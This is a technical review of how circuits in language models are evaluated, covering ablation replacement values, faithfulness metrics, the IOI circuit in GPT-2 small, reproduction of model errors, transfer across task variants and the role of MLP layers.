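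Miller and colleagues found a case where the choice of reference prompts almost entirely determines the result. They tested a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the entire model, it was right about a third of the time, about what guessing would achieve. When they resampled the entire model from prompts about athletes in other sports, it was never right, because every replacement favored a wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling and far better under mean ablation. Miller and colleagues add that the researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to list everything it needs, so the 0% score doesn't refute their claim.

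### Six choices and the IOI score

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in any ablation test of a circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two with the same combination. Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit and the ACDC search differ in four of the six:

| Choice | Options | IOI circuit test | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity of the graph | Layers, heads, MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
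| What to overwrite | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample, noise | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit does not list | Those not listed | All |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run | Corrupt a clean run | Corrupt a clean run |
| Set of components | The circuit or its complement | Complement | Complement |

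The last two choices affect which clean signals reach later components. A researcher can run a clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations, and in both cases look for the normal answer. But restoring a head's clean output sends it to every later component, including along edges that are not in the circuit. Corrupting all the edges outside the circuit prevents this.

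Miller and colleagues varied the ablation choices for the IOI circuit while keeping the circuit fixed. They measured the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues' original procedure had given 87%.

Switching from node ablation to edge ablation raised the score substantially. With edge ablation at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version matches their hypothesis most closely. Edge ablation removes more than node ablation because it also cuts connections between circuit heads when those connections aren't part of the circuit. The higher score therefore suggests that some of these connections normally weaken the preference for the right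 name.

Resampling from ABC prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them, although the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. Ablating at every position, instead of sparing the circuit's heads where the circuit lists them, also lowered the score. Across all the combinations, some results fell below 0%, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name. (These are summaries over many prompts, and single prompts vary far more.)

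Scores also rose with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the average. Sampling error would produce this pattern. The average of a single prompt is a resample, and adding prompts brings it closer to the true mean, so using a small set falls between resampling and replacing with the mean.

Miller and colleagues found the same pattern outside IOI, in a circuit that predicts argument names in Python documentation in a four-layer attention-only model. Its edge-level score was much better with the mean than with resampling. The circuit did poorly when they kept its heads active only at the positions its discoverers had named, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions in the prompt.

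### A model whose correct circuit depends on the ablation

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI, so these results can't show which score is right. Miller and colleagues therefore turned to X-Proportion, a Tracr-compiled model whose algorithm is known from its source code. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, so after "y, x, z, x" it outputs 0.5. The model has two layers with one head each, and its algorithm uses only four nodes: the input, MLP0, the head in layer 1 and the output.

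The disputed edge runs from the input directly to that head. According to the source code, the head uses only the encoding of each token's position from this edge. Position 3 has the same encoding in every prompt, so resampling the edge gives the head the same positional information and doesn't change the output. The edge therefore seems unnecessary, and a circuit found by resampling leaves it out. Zero ablation sets the edge to zero, which removes the positional information and makes the model fail, so a circuit found this way includes the edge.

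This explains ACDC's poor results with corrupted prompts on two compiled models. Conmy and colleagues had scored the edges it found under resampling against the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges needed under resampling as the answer key, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, as did two other search methods that they had adapted to work on edges.

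Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless the ablation is also specified. For X-Proportion, the researcher has to decide whether working out a token's position is part of the task. Either answer is reasonable, and the source code can't be used to choose between them, because the model does use the edge and the edge does carry the same thing every time.

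### Where the choice matters most

The same sensitivity appears in larger models. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) alternates between pruning edges and training a small set of added weights, so that a model performs a chosen task through fewer connections. The pruning replaces removed edges with activations from matched corrupted prompts, and under this replacement three edges are enough for 97% accuracy on the Python documentation task in Google's Gemma-3-1B. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit for the same task and model scores 0.00, worse than guessing among the four possible arguments.

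A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B also scores 0.00 under mean ablation, though this comparison is less clean because the smallest circuits that passed the original test in this model had over 540 edges. Not every circuit of this size fails, since one in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B keeps an accuracy of 0.92 under mean ablation. The failure isn't a side effect of the extra training either, because circuits from untrained searches were about as sensitive when they cut a similar share of the graph. Most of the circuits from those searches that survived a change of replacement rule kept the majority of the graph's edges. Senthil Kumar takes this to suggest that sensitivity grows with the number of ablated edges. If so, the scores of the small circuits that researchers most want depend most on the replacement value.

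Studies that ablate only a few components fit this pattern. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high and learns to answer new sums the same way. Ablating the heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition on every example, whether their output was replaced with zero, a mean or a value specific to the example. Because all three replacements gave the same result, it is unlikely to be due to the choice of replacement.

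How much the choice of replacement matters also depends on the measurement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tries to identify the IOI circuit's backup heads, and scores each ranking of heads by how often a true backup ranks above another head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. A ranking that accounts for what else has failed scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacements. Part of the simpler method's instability therefore came from testing heads one at a time.

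Zero ablation is the hardest method to justify as a general rule. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports the kind of misleading result this would predict. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads beat the proposed circuit on several languages when all other heads were set to zero, yet removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the comparison set's high score may come from redundancy, or from silencing heads that had been interfering with the answer.

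### Finding the least harmful constant

Optimal ablation is an attempt to make the choice on principle. Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done without the component. They allow any replacement that carries no information about the current prompt, and pick the one that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, L\big(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = c)),\, M(x)\big)$$

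Here $L$ measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's, and the average is over the task's prompts. Replacing the removed parts with zero, the mean or a random resample can't give a lower average loss than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, so they are among the candidates for $a^*$. The loss from random resampling is an average of the losses of many constants, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Any extra loss from these three replacements must come from spoofing, because $a^*$ contains no more information about the prompt than they do.

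The extra loss is large. Li and Janson ablated every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. By this account, most of the loss measured with these usual methods comes from disruption caused by the replacement itself. Using activations from matched corrupted prompts caused much less of this disruption, and the loss under optimal ablation was 89% of the loss under that method. These prompts share most of their tokens with the original, so their activations conflict less with the rest of the network.

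The choice of rule also affects how the hand-built IOI circuit compares with automatically discovered ones. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson found had 29% less loss than the hand-built one. Under the other rules, discovered circuits with fewer edges had 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson argue that the hand-built circuit probably contains the important components because it rests on a careful study of the mechanism, so a rule under which it scores so poorly is likely to be measuring something else. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that Wang and colleagues found the right components, which is part of what a faithfulness test should establish.

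Tuning the constants creates the opposite risk. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, though they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The best constant can also supply any information that is the same on every prompt of the task, such as the expectation of a name. As with mean ablation, the circuit does not explain that information.

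### Activations the model never produces

All of these rules can produce activations that no real prompt would cause, which researchers call off-distribution. The network's behaviour on them may reveal little about how it normally works, because training never shaped that behaviour.

Mean ablation can give a model an activation it would never produce naturally. If a model stores the days of the week as seven points around a circle, their average is the centre, which represents no day. Resampling may also create an unnatural state. Each replacement is an activation the model really produced, but the other activations still come from the current prompt, so the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for a simple case. If all natural activations lie within a disc of radius $r$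 centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Their general version covers every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention in real networks, and all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

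Li and Janson doubt that staying on-distribution is a sensible goal inside a network. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing almost any neuron alone creates an impossible combination of values. They instead judge a change by whether it gives later computation misleading information. Grant and colleagues similarly distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. In the ReLU example, replacing $h = 1$ with $h = -5$ is a large change, but it has no effect because the neuron outputs zero either way. Divergence is pernicious when it activates pathways that real prompts never use, particularly if those pathways then produce the expected answer.

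Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell these cases apart. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an unusual activation could trigger them. Liu and Chen then changed activations to try to flip the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". They could check which successes had depended on the hidden pathways by switching those pathways off.

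Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures did worse than chance because these interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the legitimate ones. A better test forces later neurons back into the range they have on real prompts and checks whether the answer stays the same. It worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

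In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on out-of-range neurons. This is reassuring for ordinary patching, although the check would miss abnormal combinations of in-range activations. Results were worse for interventions designed by an optimiser. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained a search for effective directions on models containing the more visible kinds of planted pathway, and 81–100% of its successes ran mainly through those pathways. In an unmodified seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, they ran a similar search on subject–verb agreement, and about 30% of its successes depended on out-of-range activity. They had barred that search from the directions carrying the genuine signal, so the figure doesn't apply to normal use. Their experiments also altered one activation at a time to change an answer, whereas a circuit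 test overwrites most of the network and tries to preserve the answer. Still, the constants in optimal ablation also come from an optimiser, so the possibility that Li and Janson mention is harder to dismiss.

### Arbitrary scores or different questions

A sceptic can argue that faithfulness scores are arbitrary, because the same circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference under one reasonable procedure, more than 100% under another and a negative percentage under a third. Researchers who had used a different procedure might have kept different edges and described a different algorithm.

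Miller and colleagues supply much of the evidence for that charge, but they also reply that the choice of ablation helps define the question being asked. They suggest using zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include the mechanism for deciding that a name comes next, and means over ABC prompts if that decision is taken for granted. Similarly, a circuit described in terms of edges needs an edge-level test, and one described at particular positions needs a test at those positions. On this view, disagreement between two scores is not troubling if they answer different questions.

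The reply works for X-Proportion, where the two rules treat an identifiable piece of information differently, and it explains much of the effect of changing the reference prompts. It can't explain the gap between mean ablation and resampling over the same ABC prompts. Both rules keep what those prompts have in common and delete what distinguishes the current one, so the circuit must supply the same information under both. The gap comes from how much the replacement values disrupt the rest of the network. The effect of using more ABC prompts is likewise due to measurement error. Zero ablation is also a doubtful test of the broader question about names, because it mixes the loss of that information with whatever harm an arbitrary value does. Averages over general text, like the ones Gao and colleagues used, are a more direct test.

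The researchers who proposed causal scrubbing, a stricter test based on resampling, object that mean ablation can push the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way and remove variation the model depends on. Gao and colleagues, who use mean ablation, reply that the loss in faithfulness is tolerable and that the method yields much more complete circuits than patching does. They also report that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

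*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the MIB benchmark for circuit discovery gives every prompt a fixed counterfactual partner, so all circuits are tested with the same replacements. This removes one source of disagreement between research groups and makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't make the scores correct, since a circuit tuned to those partners could still fail with others. Testing a circuit under several replacement rules, with the same reference prompts, gives better evidence that it is faithful. If its score holds under means, resampled activations and optimal constants, the score is unlikely to be an artifact of the replacement values. Even then, the circuit explains only what varies across the reference prompts.

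## How closely the circuit's answers match the model's

Even when the replacement values cause no problems, a circuit's score usually reduces hundreds or thousands of prompts to one number, but researchers can infer the model's mechanism from the circuit only if the two match on individual prompts. How much they can learn about individual prompts from the score depends on what they measure and when they average.

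### Scores based on the logit difference

Wang and colleagues averaged first. They computed the mean logit difference for GPT-2 small, 3.56, and for the IOI circuit, and found a gap of 0.46. This is 13% of 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Miller and colleagues call this measure the logit difference recovered. For a single prompt $x$ it is

$$R(x) = \frac{F(x)_{\text{right}} - F(x)_{\text{wrong}}}{M(x)_{\text{right}} - M(x)_{\text{wrong}}} \times 100$$

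where $F(x)_{\text{right}}$ is the circuit's logit for the right name and $M(x)_{\text{right}}$ is the full model's.

A circuit with a smaller gap isn't necessarily better. Wang and colleagues also tested a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative name movers and the backup heads. Its gap was 0.1, so by this measure it matched the model more closely than the 26-head circuit. But it was easier to show that the naïve circuit was missing parts the model uses.

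The percentage also treats a logit difference of zero as the lowest possible result, which it often isn't. If the replacement activations come from a prompt with a different answer, a model with everything ablated will tend to prefer that other answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore use normalised faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

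Here $m$ is the mean logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated model −1.5. The simple percentage is 2/3.5, or 57%, while the normalised score is (2 + 1.5)/(3.5 + 1.5), or 70%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, even for the same circuit and prompts.

Accuracy is an even coarser measure. For the docstring circuit, which predicts argument names in Python documentation, accuracy is how often the right name gets the highest score. The full model scored 56%. A circuit of eight heads scored 42%, and adding three more heads raised that to 58%. The totals for the full model and the larger circuit are close, but they don't show whether the two succeed on the same prompts. Both could be right on as few as 14% of prompts, with exactly one of them right on each of the others.

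### Averages and individual prompts

The order of averaging can change the result a great deal. Suppose a test has two prompts:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2.25 | 100% or 187.5% |

Dividing the circuit's mean by the model's gives 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 187.5%. The circuit matches the model on neither prompt, since it is one logit too low on the first and one too high on the second.

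Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues instead averaged each prompt's percentage, the IOI circuit's score was substantially higher, and several prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. These outliers probably occur when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the prompt scores 10,000%, although the two differ by only about one logit.

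Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so near-ties can't explain the rest of the variation. The circuit also scored consistently higher on prompts that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John...") than on those that mention it second. The original test pooled the two orders. When Miller and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer, the docstring circuit's results also varied widely between prompts.

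Miller and colleagues conclude that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good mean, because otherwise very high scores partly cancel very low ones in the mean. They also recommend reporting the worst cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a related finding that circuits generalise poorly to adversarially chosen test prompts.

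### Matching the whole distribution

KL divergence, which several search methods try to minimise, avoids this cancellation. For one prompt it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_M \,\|\, p_C) = \sum_{t} p_M(t)\, \log \frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)}$$

where $p_M(t)$ and $p_C(t)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token $t$, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is never negative, so a mismatch on one prompt can't offset a mismatch on another.

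The circuit's most likely answer can differ from the model's even when the divergence between them is low. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.49 and "John" 0.51, and the circuit reverses the two numbers. The divergence is 0.0008, but the most likely name changes from "John" to "Mary". If the model gives "Mary" 0.99 and the circuit gives "Mary" 0.80, with the rest going to "John" in both cases, the divergence is 0.18, but "Mary" is still the most likely name.

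Geng and colleagues checked how often this kind of disagreement affects the choice between circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same search method had found for the same task in an ordinary language model. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on one set of prompts and by its answers on another. On most tasks, the answer score was how often the circuit gave the model's own answer, right or wrong. Depending on the method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence had the worse answer score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, even though both tests used resampled activations.

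They also made pairs of circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones. In 4.4–7.8% of these pairs, the worse circuit had the lower KL divergence, and it performed worse by an average of between one and four percentage points. With resampling, the circuit with the lower KL divergence usually gives the better answers, but there are enough exceptions that researchers should check the answers too.

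### Summaries over many circuit sizes

All these scores apply to a circuit of one size, and a method that does well at one size may do badly at another. Mueller and colleagues therefore have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. With $C_k$ as the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

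$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR and CMD can rank methods differently, because a higher CPR is better while the best CMD is 0. If one method's circuits all have a faithfulness of 1.3 and another's all have 0.9, the first method has the better CPR (1.3 against 0.9) and the second has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.3). A circuit can outperform the full model. In the docstring model, for example, removing two heads raised accuracy from 56% to 72%.

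Mueller and colleagues say that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, and they designed a metric for each. CPR is better for finding components that help the model do the task, while CMD is better for explaining the whole algorithm, including parts that make the answer worse.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying components with a negative effect. Such a method ranks these components highly and includes them in its smallest circuits, which lowers those circuits' scores. The objection is reasonable when CMD is used to test how well a method ranks components. CMD still has the better target for testing the circuits themselves, because a circuit with the model's negative components but too few of the positive ones doesn't behave like the model.

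Neither summary shows much about individual prompts or small circuits. Faithfulness is computed from means, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) notes that it reaches 1 when the circuit recovers the model's mean outcome. Differences between the circuit and the model on individual prompts can therefore cancel out before the integral is taken. The integral also gives equal weight to equal ranges of $k$, so circuits with at least 20% of the model's edges make up 80% of the range, while circuits small enough for a person to study, those with under 2% of the edges, make up only 2%.

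### The model's errors

Counting matching answers prompt by prompt is a weak test of a circuit when the model is almost always right, though it seems to solve these problems. In Geng and colleagues' test, the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99% of held-out prompts. But GPT-2 small picks the right name more than 99% of the time, so a program that always named the right person would match it about as often.

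Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, avoided this problem by separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. They gave each prompt a fixed list of possible answers, such as the two names in an IOI sentence, and recorded which one the model scored highest and which one the circuit scored highest. They then measured how often the two choices matched within each group. On the model's errors, the circuit had to give the same wrong answer to count as agreeing.

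GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI test prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all of these errors and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right. Under mean ablation the results were:

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
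| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits agree with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of its errors. Since the task has two possible answers, random guessing would reproduce half the errors. The hand-built circuit reproduces 15% and gives the right name on the other 85%. The three automated searches were designed to match the model's full output distribution and didn't use the correct answers, so their circuits weren't simply built to get the task right.

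Changing the replacement values changed the size of the gap but didn't remove it. With resampled activations, the hand-built circuit reproduced 40.6% of the model's errors, but its agreement with the model on correct answers fell to about 91%. With optimal constants, it reproduced 10% of the errors.

Results outside IOI were more mixed. On the docstring task, the model chooses among 14 argument names and is wrong about 35% of the time. The eight-head circuit had an almost perfect average score on this task, with a normalised faithfulness of 1.017 under mean ablation, but it gave the same answer as the model on only about 62% of prompts. It matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. A 500-edge EAP-IG circuit for the same task matched 65.6% of the correct answers and 69.4% of the errors, so a circuit can reproduce the model's errors about as often as its correct answers.

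Zhang and colleagues also tested larger models on subtraction and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. On ARC's harder questions, circuits from the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2 had a CPR of 1.00 and a CMD of 0.05, both close to ideal. Yet the circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

### Why circuits lose the errors

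The hand-built IOI circuit agrees with the model much less often on the model's errors than on its correct answers, and close calls explain little of this gap. When the model only slightly prefers an answer, right or wrong, a small change in the logits is enough to reverse it, so the circuit could miss more errors because more of them are close. To test this, Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the 884 IOI errors with correct answers on which the model's top two logits were about equally far apart, to within 0.1. The circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct answers and 14.8% of the matched errors.

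Closeness explains much more on ARC. On the harder questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 agreed with the model on 80.0% of all the model's correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, which was lower than the 54.9% agreement on the model's errors. For Gemma on the easier questions, matching still left gaps of 15 to 21 points at three circuit sizes.

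The search might also fail to capture the model's errors because its examples include so few of them. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, since errors made up 38% of the examples used to find Gemma's circuits for the harder ARC questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on IOI by rerunning ACDC with the model's errors given half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with GPT-2 small's error rate, this change would gain about 245 matches on errors and lose about 7,600 on correct answers. A search that used 500 errors and 500 correct answers had a similar result.

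Alternatively, the circuit may just lean too far towards the right name, which a uniform correction would fix. This seems to explain part of the loss. When Zhang and colleagues took replacement activations from prompts that the model gets wrong, the circuits reproduced more of the model's errors, but adding a constant to the repeated name's logit worked at least as well. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the new replacements restored anything specific to each prompt.

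### Restoring omitted heads

Zhang and colleagues next searched for parts missing from the hand-built IOI circuit. They considered all 144 heads at 25 kinds of token position, which gave 3,574 possible additions. They used gradients to pick promising ones and tested these by adding them to the circuit. The search rewarded agreement on errors and penalised extra size and any loss of more than half a percentage point on correct answers.

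The chosen extension adds 63 components to the circuit, each an attention head at one kind of position. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model answered incorrectly, the extension raised agreement on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so total agreement improved only slightly. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

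This improvement is hard to attribute to the extension's size or to a general shift towards the wrong name. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Adding a constant to the repeated name's logit, chosen to reduce agreement on correct answers by the same amount, reproduced only 20.4%. The extension also improved agreement under a different replacement rule. With resampled activations, it raised agreement on errors from 40.9% to 60.9% and on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%.

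Zhang and colleagues then traced how the additions produced the 137 recovered errors. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", for example, the model wrongly prefers "Courtney". In one route to this error, some of the restored heads carry information from the position of the object, "bone", to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This changes the S-inhibition heads' signal, so the name movers attend more to the repeated name and copy it.

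To test this route, they took the changed S-inhibition signal from the extended circuit and patched it into the queries of the original circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones. The original circuit then gave the same wrong answer as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. In a separate test, they replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what those heads would read there if the object were "snack". This restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated the change with the S-inhibition heads held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore influences the answer largely through these heads, although the experiment doesn't identify which property of a word like "bone" matters.

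The other route starts at the right name. Five heads in the first layer, together with later MLPs, change how the model represents that name, which changes the keys that the name movers use to find it. The ordinary name movers then retrieve the name less, and the negative ones retrieve it more. Patching only these keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching the keys at other positions reproduced none.

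These experiments are more informative than a higher agreement score because they show that particular signals cause particular wrong answers. But they cover only one circuit, one task and the errors that the extension recovered. The extension also adds 63 parts to a 26-part circuit, which makes the circuit much harder to read as a simple algorithm.

### Other versions of the same task

A circuit can also match the model on the prompts used to find it but fail when the wording changes. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with 32 versions of four tasks. For IOI, they varied the number of people, the order of the names and whether the sentence was active or passive, and they replaced names with labels such as "Person X". For each version, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit made up of the top 5% of edges, then tested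 that circuit on related versions. They counted a circuit as failing if it did worse than the target version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

Across three models they compared 136 pairs of versions:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other version | 43 |
| Only one did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

All nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, but only three of the 21 IOI pairs did, and none of the seven IOI pairs in GPT-2 small did.

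One of the largest drops in faithfulness came on a task that lists eight objects and their boxes, then asks what one box contains. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though the prompts differed only in which box they asked about.

Rai and colleagues take the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for versions of one task. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. The mechanism for one version might contain everything needed for the other, or the two mechanisms might partly overlap. The search could also have dropped edges that one version barely needs, even if the model processes both in much the same way. Edge overlap doesn't show which explanation is right. On a scale where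 1 means identical circuits, the median was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred fully.

Testing on a broader mix of prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with the box questions in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on box questions |
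|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Box questions only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, while the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit appears to be the two circuits joined together, since 98% of its edges are in at least one of them. A researcher who saw only its high scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

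Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before the search by which edges matter most on each one. Their clustering method largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. For the other pairs, it produced no more consistent structure than random grouping. The method can suggest where a model may be using different mechanisms, but researchers still have to test each suggestion.

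### Whether a circuit has to explain mistakes

A defender of the IOI circuit could reply that its discoverers wanted to explain how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, not why it makes mistakes. When the model succeeds, the circuit almost always gives the same name. The model's errors may come from influences that have little to do with the task, such as the word "bone". Common practice fits this view. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally perform a task well for a mechanistic analysis to be meaningful. In the part of their benchmark that looks for concepts inside a model, they discard every prompt the model gets wrong, though they suggest that future versions could try to explain these failures.

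This reply is unconvincing because most of the errors that Zhang and colleagues recovered came from the same S-inhibition and name mover heads that produce right answers, not from a separate process that occasionally interfered. Those heads were responding to inputs that the circuit leaves out. The same inputs are probably present when the model answers correctly, but are too weak or too favourable to change the result. If so, the circuit's account of the correct answers is also incomplete, because it omits something that affects how strongly the model prefers "Mary".

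If GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the one that introduces the two people and the one in which John gives something away. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repeated names. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these prompts could have been found without the circuit, and that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover.

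Zhang and colleagues treat error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit's mechanism, because agreement with the model's errors can rise even when nothing inside the circuit changes. For a small Qwen model on ARC, they added a fitted correction to the circuit's logit for each answer letter. Agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on correct answers.

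Researchers can still limit their claim to the prompts the model gets right, but the circuit then explains only part of the model's behavior on the task. The IOI results support the claim that 26 heads, with the MLPs running and the other heads ablated, can usually identify the indirect object. To claim that GPT-2 small uses this circuit to choose names, researchers would also have to account for the prompts on which it chooses the wrong one. *Slaying the Hydra* makes a similar distinction between the performance a circuit can support and how much the intact model depends on it.

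## Early MLP layers that circuits leave out

When the 26 heads of the IOI circuit are tested, all twelve of GPT-2 small's MLPs still run on the real prompt. The circuit's score therefore partly reflects the MLPs' contribution, especially that of MLP0, whose output is part of the input to every head after layer 0. Leaving the MLPs out of the description matters little if they only put words into a form the heads can use. But if they do part of the task, the circuit is an incomplete account of how the model does it, however well the outputs match.

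### Three senses of "excluded"

When researchers say a circuit excludes a layer, they may mean that they ablated the layer. ACDC does this when it cuts all of an MLP's edges, and García-Carrasco and colleagues do it when they replace a whole MLP with a constant. If the circuit still works, it doesn't need the layer's response to the current prompt, though it may need the layer's average output.

When researchers say a circuit excludes a layer, they may mean only that they left the layer running and did not explain it. The IOI circuit excludes MLPs in this sense. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between token positions, which the task requires. That is a reason to study heads first, but it doesn't show that the MLPs are unimportant.

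Finally, some models have no MLP layers, including the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed and the four-layer model behind the docstring circuit. Circuits in these models can't leave out an MLP, but they may not carry over to models with MLPs, where earlier MLPs change the input to the attention heads.

### Knocking out the MLPs in IOI

Wang and colleagues tested the MLPs in an appendix, separately from the circuit. They ablated one MLP at a time in the otherwise intact model. Ablating MLP0 changed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred "John" to "Mary". Ablating any other single MLP had little effect. But when they ablated all eleven MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell from about 3.56 to −1.1, which they describe as similar to the effect of ablating MLP0 alone.

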